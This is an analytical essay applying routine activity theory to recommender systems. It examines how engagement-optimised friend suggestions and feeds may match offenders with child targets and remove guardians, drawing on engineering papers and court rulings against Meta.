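# How Engagement-Driven Recommendation Can Bring Offenders and Targets Together and Remove Guardians

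## Offenders, targets, guardians and recommendation systems

A social network's friend-suggestion feature picks accounts that each user seems likely to follow. If an adult who seeks contact with children already follows several children's accounts, the feature can suggest more.

Software now arranges many first meetings between strangers. It suggests whom to follow and what to watch, selects who sees an advertisement, and matches drivers with passengers. Often this software is an engagement optimizer, a system that chooses what or whom to show by using patterns in past data to predict clicks, follows, replies or time spent. Criminologists have studied for decades how ordinary daily life brings offenders and victims together, and much of what they learned applies to these systems, with some adjustment. Their main tool is routine activity theory, which holds that a crime requires a likely offender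 and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence or action protects the target, such as a friend, bystander, parent or moderator.

### Routine activity theory

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) to explain why crime in the United States rose so steeply between 1947 and 1974, even though poverty and several other conditions usually blamed for crime had eased. They attributed the rise to greater opportunity for crime. They limited the theory to predatory crimes of direct contact, in which one person takes or damages the person or property of another. These crimes require the offender and the target to be in the same place at the same time.

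Since a crime needs all the elements, crime can rise with no change in the number of offenders. Suppose 100 offenders each come across ten possible targets a week, and one target in ten has nobody nearby to protect it. Offenders then meet unguarded targets 100 times a week. If people's habits change so that one target in five is unprotected, this happens 200 times a week, with the same offenders and the same motives. The standard example of an unguarded target is a house that stands empty during working hours.

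To test the idea, Cohen and Felson calculated a household activity ratio for each year. They added the number of married women in the labour force who lived with their husbands to the number of households without a married couple, then divided the sum by the total number of households. The ratio estimates the share of households whose members spend more time away from home and family, or which own more of the portable goods that thieves want. It rose over the period and predicted the official rates of all five offences examined: homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers one country and fewer than thirty yearly observations, and the ratio is a stand-in for exposure rather than a measure of who met whom.

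In the theory, "offender" and "target" are roles in an event rather than types of people, so the same person can be an offender in one event and a target in another. "Suitable" describes how a person or thing looks to somebody considering an offence. Cohen and Felson described suitability by value, inertia (how hard the target is to move or overpower), visibility and access. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) presents all four as judgements that the offender makes. A child with a public profile is visible and easy to reach, but that is a fact about the setting, and responsibility for an offence stays with whoever commits it. For the same reason, the ratio does not blame women for taking jobs.

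The theory takes the desire to offend as given and explains only when someone has the opportunity to act on it. Researchers who use the theory acknowledge this limit, and Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, count the neglect of the offender as a weakness of the whole family of theories to which it belongs. The limit is tolerable for a friend-suggestion feature, because the platform's developers have far more control over whom a user sees than over what that user wants. It would matter more if a system also strengthened the desire to offend, because the theory cannot describe that effect.

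### Handlers, place managers and the places they run

The 1979 version had one kind of protector, the guardian. Felson later added the handler, someone with a personal hold over the likely offender, such as a parent or a probation officer. Eck added the place manager, who runs the setting where people meet and can set its rules, such as a landlord, a bar owner or, online, usually the platform. In *Police Problems*, Eck (2003) combined these roles in a diagram of one triangle inside another. The sides of the inner triangle are the offender, the target and the place. The outer triangle has a controller for each: the handler for the offender, the guardian for the target and the manager for the place.

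A guardian and a place manager can both stop the same offence, in different ways. A parent who looks through a child's messages protects that child, while a company that decides whether unknown adults may message children at all changes the risk for every child on the service, including those whose parents never check their messages.

Eck was interested in what police call a problem, a group of related incidents with a common cause. He pointed out that offenders and targets often meet without an offence occurring, so their meeting can't by itself explain why offences keep recurring in one place. He looked to the controllers for an explanation and described the whole arrangement as a set of feedback loops. An offence normally leads to corrections that bring the risk back down, such as the victim taking precautions, the guardian paying closer attention or the manager changing a rule. But an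 offender who succeeds has a reason to try again, and this loop raises the risk. A problem persists when this loop keeps running and the people who could interrupt it never hear of the offences, choose not to act, or act without effect. Each of these failures has an obvious counterpart on a platform with many users and a reporting form.

Offences also cluster. Eck noted that a small share of offenders, targets and places accounts for a large share of events. Paul and Patricia Brantingham's crime pattern theory distinguishes places by how they come to have so many offences. A crime generator draws large crowds for ordinary reasons, and offenders in the crowd come upon opportunities. Miró-Llinares and Moneva's example is a car park on the night of a concert. A crime attractor, such as a jeweller's shop, draws offenders because they already know what it offers. Ife and colleagues add the crime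 enabler, a place where offending is easy because nobody manages it properly. Their examples also include car parks, and a place can fit both categories if it draws crowds and lacks a manager.

Their online examples include forums and game servers as generators, underground drug markets as attractors, and social media with little parental or automated supervision as enablers. A general social network starts as a generator, because people join it to see their friends. Part of it could become an attractor if offenders learned that one feature reliably led them to targets. The difference matters to the place manager because a crowd that includes some offenders needs supervision, while a feature that draws offenders may need a redesign.

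Situational crime prevention, a catalogue of 25 techniques for making a setting less inviting to offenders, grew up alongside these ideas.

### Whether people can meet online

All of this assumes that people meet somewhere, and Yar (2005) asked whether that assumption holds online. Miró-Llinares and Moneva describe the doubt as concerning both distance and time. Virtual spaces, unlike streets, appear and vanish, and no distance separates one from another. The original theory relies heavily on nearness, but if every point online is equally near to every other, nearness can't explain why one person became a victim and another didn't. Cohen and Felson could also rely on shared rhythms such as the working day, whereas an online offender may write a message at one hour and the recipient may read it at any other.

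Two years earlier, John Eck and Ronald Clarke had proposed a classification of police problems that offered one possible answer. In most problems, the offender comes into contact with the target, and an analyst describes the problem by a type of behaviour and a type of environment. In what Eck and Clarke called system problems, the offender doesn't have to come into contact with the target, and a system takes the place of the environment. In his summary of the classification, Eck gave the examples of a destructive computer virus and a series of mail bombings, where the postal network takes the place of the street corner in a robbery. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing added cyberspace as an extra environment in its own version of the scheme, and noted that Eck and Clarke would regard it as a system.

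This only partly fits a friend suggestion, because an adult who befriends a child through one does come into contact with that child, first by message and sometimes later in person. The idea that a network can serve the same function as a physical place still applies.

Bradford Reyns and colleagues made that argument explicitly in 2011. According to Miró-Llinares and Moneva, they replied that cyberspace is a network of devices that lets offender and target converge even when they act at different times. Miró-Llinares and Moneva go further and argue that convergence may be more likely online than offline. An offender on a street has to travel there and be present, whereas people can come across something an offender has posted for as long as it stays up, whether or not the offender is connected. In their example, a phishing victim encounters the offence when they open the email.

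Some evidence suggests that online activity also follows daily and weekly patterns. Ife and colleagues cite research finding that the activity of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, peaked during the day and fell at night, and that most malware was delivered at weekends. Those patterns follow the hours at which people use their computers. However, the findings concern attacks on computers, so they offer little evidence about how strangers approach one another.

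Yar's own article contains the most useful reply to the objection about distance. Ife and colleagues point to a passage in which Yar observes that places on the web are not equally far apart in practice, because how easily a user finds a page depends on how well other pages link to it. A page one click away is closer than a page many clicks away. Yar concluded that the core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that virtual and physical settings differ enough to rule out a wholesale transfer.

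If distance online is measured in clicks, a recommendation system sets how far apart accounts are. Two accounts that no ordinary search would have connected are one click apart once one is suggested to the other. Nobody had such a system in mind in 1979, and a town has no close equivalent. A bar owner can decide who comes in and when to close, but doesn't introduce each customer to the stranger they are most likely to talk to.

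### How a recommender chooses

The platform first records what its users do, such as whom they follow, what they like and which posts they comment on. Most recommenders then work in two main steps. Candidate generation selects a manageable set of items or people from an enormous stock, and ranking orders that set by predicted response.

Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* (2025) describes the steps in people recommendation, which suggests accounts to follow or befriend. The system first gathers candidates from sources such as the followers of accounts the user already follows, popular accounts in the user's region, and accounts connected with topics the user has recently engaged with. Machine learning models then rank the candidates using signals such as the number of mutual friends. Finally, a filter removes blocked and deactivated accounts and checks candidates against the company's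 rules.

What the ranking favours depends on an objective that the developers set. In a typical design they take a large number of past suggestions, mark each one by whether the user accepted it, and fit a model that estimates the chance of acceptance for new ones. They may do the same for several outcomes and combine the estimates into a score:

score = w₁ × P(user follows) + w₂ × P(user follows and the account follows back)

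P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the developers choose. In an invented example, a user would follow account A with probability 0.20, and would follow it and be followed back with probability 0.05. For account B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.18, so A ranks first. If the developers raise the second weight to 5 because they value mutual follows more, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.50, so B ranks first even though the users and predictions are the same.

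Meta names five predictions it uses for Suggested Accounts and says it uses others. The five cover whether the user will follow the account, whether the account will follow back, and whether the user will afterwards see its content or visit its profile. None of them concerns whether the contact benefits either person. As Meta describes the process, it considers harm at the filtering stage, after ranking.

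Recommending content can also introduce people to each other, even though the user gets a video or a photograph and not a person. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) describes much the same sequence, in which the system gathers public posts, weighs signals about them and ranks them by predicted interest or engagement. It also predicts how informative a post is, based entirely on a language model's assessment of the post's quality. Other predictions include how likely the user is to click through to the author's profile and how likely they are to open the comments. Ranking posts partly by the likelihood of a profile visit favors posts that lead users to their authors.

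Advertising adds a third party, the advertiser, who pays to show a message and typically specifies a goal and a rough audience. The platform's delivery system then picks which members of that audience see the message. The likely offender may be the advertiser, for instance a fraudster, and the delivery system is designed to find the people most likely to respond.

A matching system pairs particular people for a particular purpose. A dating app typically ranks profiles and opens a conversation once both people have accepted. A ride-hailing service gives the user less choice. It assigns a driver, and a few minutes later two strangers are alone in a car, which is direct contact in Cohen and Felson's sense.

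## How a system trained on engagement can pair offenders with targets

A recommender can bring offenders and targets together even if nobody intended it to and none of its code refers to crime. For this to happen, offenders must behave differently from other users in the data, and the system's objective must reward it for acting on the difference. The result is offender–target matching, in which a system shows likely offenders and suitable targets to each other more often than a stated baseline would, such as a random choice from the same pool of accounts.

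Engineers at Instagram, Snapchat and VK, a Russian social network, have publicly described most of the necessary steps. They wrote about ordinary users, so any account of what happens to an offender is inferred from how the same systems work for everyone.

### From follows to suggestions

Suppose an adult who wants contact with children follows several children's accounts and likes their posts. Meta (2019) described how Instagram's Explore page then used records of such activity. A tool called ig2vec treated the accounts a person interacted with like words in a sentence. Language software can learn a list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. Ig2vec did the same for accounts, giving similar embeddings to those that people tended to visit in the same session. Two accounts about vintage tractors would get similar embeddings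 without being labelled by topic, and so would two schoolchildren's accounts if the same people looked at both.

Instagram then took the accounts a user had already engaged with, which it called seed accounts, and looked up their nearest neighbours. If the seeds are children's accounts, many of the neighbours probably are too. Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) describes a similar lookup for suggested posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and Meta (2023) extended the embeddings to use more than account IDs.

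Friend suggestions once depended more on people's existing acquaintances. Snapchat's system mainly searched nearby parts of the friendship network until its engineers introduced embedding-based retrieval. This method became the largest source of friend candidates, according to *GiGL* (2025), a description of the company's software for learning from networks. *Robust Training Objectives Improve Embedding-based Retrieval in Industrial Recommendation Systems* (2024) notes that the method can find candidates any number of friendship links away. It can therefore suggest a stranger who has no friend in common with the user.

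*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how VK ranks friend candidates in a network of 194 million users. The model learns in the usual way from past suggestions, each labeled only by whether the user added the friend. If an adult adds a suggested child and later blackmails them, the suggestion counts as a success, just as it does when two classmates add each other.

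VK's model also uses each person's age, gender and number of friends. The VK results suggest that removing age would not stop such a model from learning that a particular adult prefers children's accounts. Utushkin and colleagues measured how often different versions of the model ranked a suggestion that a user accepted above one that the same user didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.524 with only the profile details, 0.600 with only a learned representation of each user's identity, and 0.628 with both. Most of the useful information lay in the network of friendships. Children who mostly befriend each other occupy a recognisable part of that network even if nobody records their ages.

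Each accepted suggestion can then become a new training example and a new seed. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated this loop in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, using a network of 500,000 users from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and altered versions of that network. They split the users into two groups at the age of 16. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions each from among their friends of friends and accepted about one. When members of the smaller group tended to connect with each other, that group's share of all suggestions grew from round to round under collaborative filtering, which infers what people like from the choices of similar people, and under a random-walk method that Twitter used. The share grew much less under a simpler method based on mutual friends.

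The simulated users accepted suggestions without regard to group, so the growth came from the algorithms and the starting network. However, Fabbri and colleagues counted how often the system suggested a group to anyone, and their model contained no offenders, so it supports only the feedback step. In the simulations, suggestions also became concentrated on well-connected accounts. In a version with a small minority whose members tended to connect with each other, the best-connected 1% of that minority received more than 75% of its exposure after five rounds. If the same happened with children's accounts, the risk would fall repeatedly on a few of them.

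In New Mexico's case against Meta, the state's First Judicial District Court has since found that the company's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the algorithms predict engagement (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Developers can change this matching even if they never intended it. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, explained that Meta could give safety more weight in what its algorithms optimize for.

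### An illustrative calculation

Routine activity theory suggests a simple way to relate exposure to harm:

expected harm = Σ E × A × U, summed over all offender–target pairs

E is the number of times the system shows one member of a pair to the other. A is the chance that an exposure leads to an attempted offence, and U is the chance that no guardian stops the attempt. A recommender affects E most directly.

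Take a pool of 1,000 candidates that contains 70 targets, or 7%. An offender is five times as likely to follow a target as to follow anyone else in the pool, with chances of, say, 10% and 2%. The system has learned these chances and has 20 slots to fill. If it ignored them and chose at random, it would show 1.4 targets on average. If it shared out the slots in proportion to predicted follows, the targets' share would be:

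(0.07 × 5) / (0.07 × 5 + 0.93 × 1) = 0.35 / 1.28 ≈ 27%

That is between five and six of the 20 slots. If the system filled every slot with the highest predictions, targets would take all 20, because all 70 of them score higher than the other 930. Lift is the rate of an exposure in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group. Compared with users who have no preference for targets, the offender's lift is about 4 under proportional sharing and about 14 when the highest predictions fill every slot.

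All these numbers are illustrative. The example uses a factor of five because that gives a result close to the 27% versus 7% that Instagram's staff once measured, so the similarity is not evidence for the model.

Real recommenders usually show the highest scores, as in the extreme case, but their predictions are much noisier. VK's best-performing production model ranked the accepted suggestion first only about 63% of the time. An offender also has colleagues and relatives who score highly. In 2019, Instagram's Explore ranking also demoted repeated posts from the same author or seed account, which spreads the slots over more accounts but not necessarily over more kinds of account. The result is probably between 27% and nearly 100%, and the model can't be used to narrow that range.

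Suppose the offender receives 1,000 suggestions over some months, one in a hundred exposures to a target leads to an attempt, and guardians stop half of the attempts. The expected number of unstopped attempts is then 0.35 with random choice, 1.4 with proportional sharing, and 5 if targets fill every slot. The last figure is surely too high, since an offender doesn't have time to act on every suggestion.

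If the offender's real preference is five to one, more feedback helps the system estimate that ratio more accurately, but it doesn't push these numbers up without limit. The larger effect may come from candidate generation. As the offender follows more children, the system uses those children's accounts as seeds to find more candidates, which changes the pool. If targets rise from 7% to 30% of the pool, the same five-to-one preference gives them 68% of the slots under proportional sharing.

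Counting exposures can also understate the harm, because the system doesn't distribute them evenly. If 100 exposures are split equally between children for whom each exposure has a 1% chance of leading to an attempt and children for whom the chance is 3%, the expected number of attempts is 2. If the ranker then moves 30 exposures from the first group to the second because offenders respond more to the second group, the expected number rises to 2.6 with no change in total exposure.

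Platform-wide averages would show almost none of this. If one adult in a thousand is an offender and sees targets in 27% of slots, while everyone else sees them in 7%, the average is 7.02%.

### Three patterns of matching

A system may show targets to offenders, show offenders to targets, or show offenders to one another. Different signals drive each pattern, so a measure that stops one may not affect the others.

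The system needs only the offender's response to show targets to offenders. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods for matching people, distinguishes recommenders in which the viewer alone determines success, such as Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow, from reciprocal ones, such as those on dating sites, in which both people must respond. In a one-sided system, the child's wishes don't affect the ranking, and any number of adults can accept a suggestion to follow the same child.

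An offender who follows a child on Instagram may become more likely to appear in that child's suggested accounts. Meta says the signals it uses for these suggestions include whether the suggested account already follows the user and for how long. Mutual friends are also a signal, so each child who accepts the offender could raise the offender's position in the suggestions of that child's friends. Meta doesn't publish how much weight it gives these signals.

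A reciprocal rule, which predicts each person's interest in the other and combines the two figures, protects the child to some extent here. If the offender's predicted interest is 0.8 and the child's is 0.05, the ordinary average is about 0.43, but the harmonic mean, which Palomares and colleagues mention as a common choice, is only 0.09. The harmonic mean stays low unless both figures are fairly high, so it suppresses one-sided interest. But it also favours the children who seem most likely to accept a stranger, whether or not that stranger is safe.

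Offenders who follow similar accounts may also receive suggestions to follow each other. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared, on artificial networks, five algorithms that used no information about group membership. One suggests people who follow many of the same accounts as the user. If two offenders follow the same children, this algorithm would tend to suggest the offenders to each other. A friends-of-friends algorithm might suggest more children to them, since children often follow their friends.

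Introducing two offenders to each other can lead to more attempts in other pairs, for instance if the offenders encourage each other or share information about targets. The introduction itself adds nothing directly to the harm formula, because the pair contains no target, and a platform that counts only contacts between adults and children would miss it.

### When matching should and should not appear

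If the mechanism is right, matching depends on four conditions. Offenders must behave distinctively enough for the system to tell them apart, the system must count their responses as success, the pool must contain enough targets, and the objective must not penalize harm enough to prevent the matching. Removing any one of these conditions should weaken the matching, so the explanation can be tested.

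Distinctiveness is the least certain of the four. Classmates, relatives and teachers follow children too. If their activity looks the same as an offender's, the system will give them all similar suggestions, and the offender's lift over them will be close to 1. The offender may still see many children, so low lift doesn't mean low risk. Lift could also be very different if the offender is compared with adults in general rather than with adults who know children.

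Instagram's formula for suggested posts illustrates the missing penalty. As Meta set it out in 2020, a post's value is

P(like)^w₁ × (1 − P(not interested))^w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The formula includes a negative response, but it is the viewer's own. For an offender with a 30% chance of liking a child's post and a 2% chance of marking it as uninteresting, the value with both weights at 1 is 0.294, almost the same as if the negative term weren't there. Nothing in it represents the cost to the child. The system did filter out content that Instagram judged unsuitable for recommendation, but a child's harmless photograph may pass that test whoever is about to see it.

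Matching should be weak where accounts are ranked by popularity, because every user then sees much the same accounts. Platforms have little commercial reason to rank this way. In VK's comparison, ranking by popularity scored 0.505, barely better than chance. When VK added its new personalised score to the live ranker, friend additions from recommendations rose by 16% in a two-week randomised test.

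New accounts can also help test whether the pairing depends on learned behaviour. VK's model has learned nothing about someone who joined after its last training run, so it relies mostly on profile details. If the pairing does depend on learned behaviour, an offender's new account should get few suggestions of children at first and more as it becomes active, although a lookup based on seed accounts could respond sooner. If an adult with no history received as many suggestions of children as an active offender, the cause would have to be something else, such as the popularity of children's accounts in the region.

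Not every group gained exposure in the simulations. Fabbri and colleagues found that a minority whose members connected mostly with people outside it received less than its share of suggestions. Ferrara and colleagues found that algorithms could reduce a minority's visibility, especially when members of each group preferred to connect with the other group. A child whose friends are mostly adult relatives might be harder to reach through these systems than one who follows hundreds of other children.

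### Whether the system only reflects demand

A sceptic could accept that the mechanism works this way but deny that it matters, because offenders who want to find children will look for them anyway. If they would have found just as many by searching, the recommender has only saved them effort.

Evidence from shopping supports this argument. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) examined the browsing records of 2.1 million Amazon users. They looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed level. This let them attribute extra clicks on the recommended products to the recommendations rather than to a general rise in interest. They concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks on these products would probably have happened anyway. For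 example, a shopper looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might well have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

Suggestions may still have caused up to a quarter of the clicks, and the share could be larger for people than for hats. An offender can't search by name for a child they don't know exists, whereas a shopper can type "hat". But an offender may not care which child they find, and may have other ways of finding one. The Amazon estimate shows that counting contacts made through suggestions can greatly exaggerate how many the suggestions caused, but not by how much in this case.

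*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) makes a related argument using a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five political topics. When simulated users picked recommendations at random, the system led them towards the extremes. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their own preferences, they never consumed more extreme content than they would have by choosing freely from the whole catalogue. Extreme items appealed to few people, so the system learned to recommend them less. The paper presents the model as proof that this can happen rather than as a realistic picture of YouTube.

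The measure's baseline assumes that, without a recommender, a user could choose from every item in the catalogue. But an offender without a recommender could not see every child on a platform. The system could therefore show offenders fewer children than unlimited access would, yet still far more than they could have found themselves. The measure also counts only the item's value to the viewer, which makes sense for a video but leaves out the interests of a child who is recommended.

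*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) also needs careful interpretation. It found that personalised algorithms amplified sensitive content less than popularity-based or random ones did in two collections of films and stories, but it measured amplification against each user's own history. By that measure, a system would show no amplification if it recommended children's accounts to an offender in the same proportion as the offender already followed them.

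Two other experiments, neither involving offenders, show that platforms can lead people to make connections they would not otherwise have made. *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation* (2019) reports a large randomised trial in which showing people what they had in common with someone increased friendships between pairs with no mutual friends. Ordinary correlations had suggested little or no effect for such pairs. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They found that the algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was off.

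The demand argument is weakest when the system shows offenders to targets. A child who receives a suggestion to follow an unknown adult usually wasn't looking for that adult. The adult may have been looking for the child, but the suggestion gives the adult a second route to contact if the child accepts it.

A randomised experiment could test whether recommendations cause contact between adults and children or only reflect existing demand. The platform would stop suggesting children's accounts to a randomly chosen group of unconnected adults and change nothing else, including search. It would then count all new contacts between adults and children, however they began. The total would fall if recommendations cause contact, but stay the same if they only reflect demand, because adults would search for the accounts instead. Counting only contacts that began with a suggestion would not distinguish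 the two explanations, because those contacts would fall in either case.

A platform could also withhold a random set of children from suggestions to test whether the system affects how many children offenders reach or mainly which ones. If those children received fewer approaches while other children received more, this would be displacement, the movement of crime to another target, place, time or method after a preventive measure. It would mean that the system influenced which children offenders reached more than how many. Both experiments would only remove suggestions, so a platform could run them without exposing any child to a risk created for the experiment.

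## How recommendation can remove guardians

Recommenders mainly affect E, the number of exposures in the harm formula, but they and the services around them can also raise U, the chance that no guardian stops an attempt. The formula multiplies E by U, so a new design that doubled exposures and raised U from 0.5 to 0.8 would make expected harm 3.2 times as large.

Platforms log exposures, but no one records the absence of a friend who would have spoken up. The evidence on guardians therefore mostly describes how systems work and how people use them, and little of it measures offences.

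### Suggestions without a mutual friend

The older way to find friend candidates is to collect the friends of a user's friends. Each candidate therefore shares at least one friend with the user. A child can ask that friend who the candidate is, and the candidate knows that the friend may hear about any bad behaviour.

*Embedding Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation* (Shi, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2023) explains why Snapchat looked beyond friends of friends for people to recommend. Searching only friends of friends found few good candidates where few people used the app, and searching one link further was too slow. Embedding-based retrieval avoids both problems, but it can suggest people who share no friend with the user. Its model learns from users' profiles and friendships, comparing real friends with random pairs and adjusting the embeddings until those of friends are more alike.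 The messaging app Hike had already adopted embeddings to search beyond friends of friends, according to *Heterogeneous Edge Embeddings for Friend Recommendation* (2019).

In a four-week randomised test, Snapchat kept the friends-of-friends search and added the new source for some users. Friendships made through suggestions rose by 5% to 10%, depending on the market. The two methods' top suggestions hardly overlapped, but users sent and accepted requests at similar rates with both. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the new candidates had no mutual friend with the user, but if many did, users were not noticeably warier of them.

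Snapchat later changed the search again. *GiGL* describes a version, now the default, that starts from the embeddings of a user's friends instead of the user's own. The search therefore uses friends again, but a candidate can resemble a user's friend without having met that friend.

Two users with no mutual friends on the app may still have mutual friends in real life. *Improving Embedding-Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation with ANN Query Expansion* (2024) describes Snapchat's Quick Add as suggesting people whom the user probably already knows outside the app. For example, a classmate who joined yesterday could share thirty friends with the user in the classroom but none on the app.

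A mutual friend does not always protect a pupil. Once an offender has befriended one pupil in a class, that pupil's other friends become the offender's friends of friends, and the shared connection may make the offender look trustworthy. Limiting suggestions to friends of friends would therefore protect the first pupil better than the rest.

### Feeds full of strangers

Friends' posts have also become a small part of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case *FTC v. Meta*. Both apps once showed mainly friends' posts, but these have been replaced mostly by short videos from strangers, which an algorithm recommends. Original posts from friends now make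 up about 5% of what users see in Instagram's main feed.

Meta had an interest in these numbers because it was arguing that its apps compete with TikTok and YouTube, not just with other networks of friends. The numbers also describe American users in general, so the shares for children could differ.

When a friend posts a photograph, many of the people who read the comments know one another, and some may notice if an unknown adult becomes too familiar. Under a stranger's video, hardly anyone knows the 13-year-old who has started replying to an adult. Watching a video doesn't itself involve contact, so the loss of these guardians matters for viewers who go on to comment, visit a profile or answer a message. Shares of time spent don't measure how many viewers do this.

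Besides recommendation, the court attributed the change to the spread of smartphones and group chats, which let people keep up with close friends without posting to a thousand acquaintances. A group chat may even protect its members better than a feed did if they talk about who has been contacting them, but they can't see a stranger's approach to another member for themselves.

### Audiences without bystanders

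A less visible effect of personalised delivery is that it separates a target from other people who might have seen the same thing. Meta says Instagram's suggested posts depend on each user's own activity, including how much time the user has spent on an author over the past 84 days. Two friends on the same sofa, or a parent and child, can therefore get entirely different posts.

Engagement-driven recommendation can reduce the number of guardians even if the audience stays the same size. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen people would recognise and report a fraudulent post, but only one of the 1,000 people most likely to engage with it would. If the platform shows the post to the second group instead of the first, it gets one report instead of 20. The same reasoning applies to scam advertisements.

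Recommendation can also remove people who object to a post from its author's audience. On Instagram, someone who selects "Not Interested" on a post stops seeing posts from that author. This spares the viewer, but unless they also report the post, it leaves the author with an audience less likely to object.

All of this is inferred from how the system works, and some harms still have an audience. Eric Crites, the head of a school in Santa Fe, told New Mexico's First Judicial District Court that trouble on Instagram always draws in many people, because everyone finds out when somebody posts something horrible. Personalised delivery probably removes more bystanders from grooming and fraud, which usually don't depend on being seen, than from public humiliation, which does.

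### Private messages and the Nevada case

People now post publicly far less and share mainly through private messages, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found. Bystanders can't see a private message unless someone shows it to them. If the message disappears after viewing, a parent who checks the phone the next day won't find it. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the platform can't read it either.

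The evidence that disappearing messages help offenders is thin, and they have received much less scrutiny than encryption. A representative of New Mexico named Snapchat, which is known for disappearing messages, as the main platform for sextortion, in which an offender threatens to expose intimate images. Disappearing messages may contribute to this, but Snapchat differs from its rivals in many other ways.

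Nevada asked a court to stop Meta from encrypting Messenger by default for users under 18 in the state. Meta had offered encryption as an option since 2016 and began making it the default in December 2023. The Nevada Eighth Judicial District Court issued its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) in July, but the judge relied on evidence from a March 2024 hearing.

Anthony Gonzales, a criminal investigator for the state, testified that moving a child from Facebook or Instagram to a private messaging service is part of the grooming process. He considered Messenger riskier than Apple's iMessage because Messenger connects directly to apps where adults can find children. In a 2019 memo for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's staff had similarly described offenders identifying children in a "town square" and taking them into a "living room". Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, testified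 that the memo's line about locking children in an unsafe place was a prediction of what the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children would say, not Meta's own view.

The centre receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material and passes them to the police. Meta made more than 27 million reports in 2022 across its services, 85% of the total. On Messenger, according to an internal document, over 90% of the action Meta took on its own initiative concerned images of child exploitation, and users reported few such cases. Gonzales explained that children and their parents are often too ashamed to come forward. User reports are therefore unlikely to replace scanning.

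After December 2023, Nevada received fewer reports from Meta, and the judge noted that nobody had presented another explanation. This is weak evidence of how much protection children lost, because Meta was still introducing the change at the time of the hearing and the order doesn't give the size of the fall. Fewer reports also mean less detection, but not necessarily more abuse.

Protection can also look stronger than it was if it is judged by the number of reports. In the New Mexico case, the commander of the state's internet crimes against children unit called most of Meta's reports "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to read about 75% of them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed the contents.

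Meta argued that encryption also protects children, because it can stop a hacker from stealing an intimate picture that one teenager sends another and using it for extortion. Davis also testified that many exploited children know the people who exploit them, and that secure messages let these children ask for help. This is a good objection to treating every observer as a guardian, since the relative who reads a child's messages is sometimes the offender. However, encryption offers little protection against a relative who can pick up the unlocked phone.

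Gonzales confirmed that services other than Meta's accounted for about 90% of the crimes reported to the state's exploitation unit in southern Nevada in 2023. He also agreed that offenders could use other encrypted services if Messenger were not encrypted.

The judge found it reasonably likely that Meta had broken Nevada's deceptive trade law by publicly presenting encrypted Messenger as safe for children while leaving out risks its own staff had discussed. The order bars such false statements and omissions about young users in Nevada. It doesn't require Meta to turn encryption off, because the judge reasoned that the law forbids deception, not encryption itself, but the state may ask for that again. The judge accepted that encryption makes crimes against children harder to investigate, but found the evidence of its effect on police work mixed and said the state had not proved actual interference.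 The order therefore settles more about what Meta may tell parents than about whether encryption makes children more or less safe.

### Encryption without recommendation

A month later, the New Mexico court considered WhatsApp, which is encrypted but doesn't recommend people or content. The judge found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the public nuisance that Meta had to abate. In the judge's view, the risks of communication came principally from what Facebook and Instagram recommend, and recommended connections between adults and adolescents caused the most significant harm. The judge also found that the privacy benefits of WhatsApp's encryption outweighed any risk it posed to adolescents.

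Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist who treats victims of sex trafficking, had testified to the same court that social media, including WhatsApp, lets predators from anywhere target children. The judgment doesn't record how the offenders in her cases first found the children. If they met on Instagram and then moved to WhatsApp, the move raised U without affecting E. If they met through a WhatsApp group, then an app without a recommender can also bring offenders and children together.

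The comparison supports the view that recommendation creates dangerous meetings that encryption alone would not. It doesn't show that private messaging is harmless once a meeting has happened. It also comes from a judge's weighing of testimony rather than a controlled study, and the apps differ in other ways. For instance, WhatsApp contacts usually begin with a phone number.

The judge's orders on encryption were more cautious than the finding on WhatsApp might suggest. Meta had already stopped offering end-to-end encryption on Instagram, and the court barred the company from restoring it for five years. The court refused to ban encryption on Facebook, partly because few adolescents in New Mexico use it there. The orders thus keep encryption off Instagram, which has both a recommender and many young users. The judgment doesn't state this as a principle, but it would make sense if the danger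 comes from combining the three.

### A place manager that gains from activity

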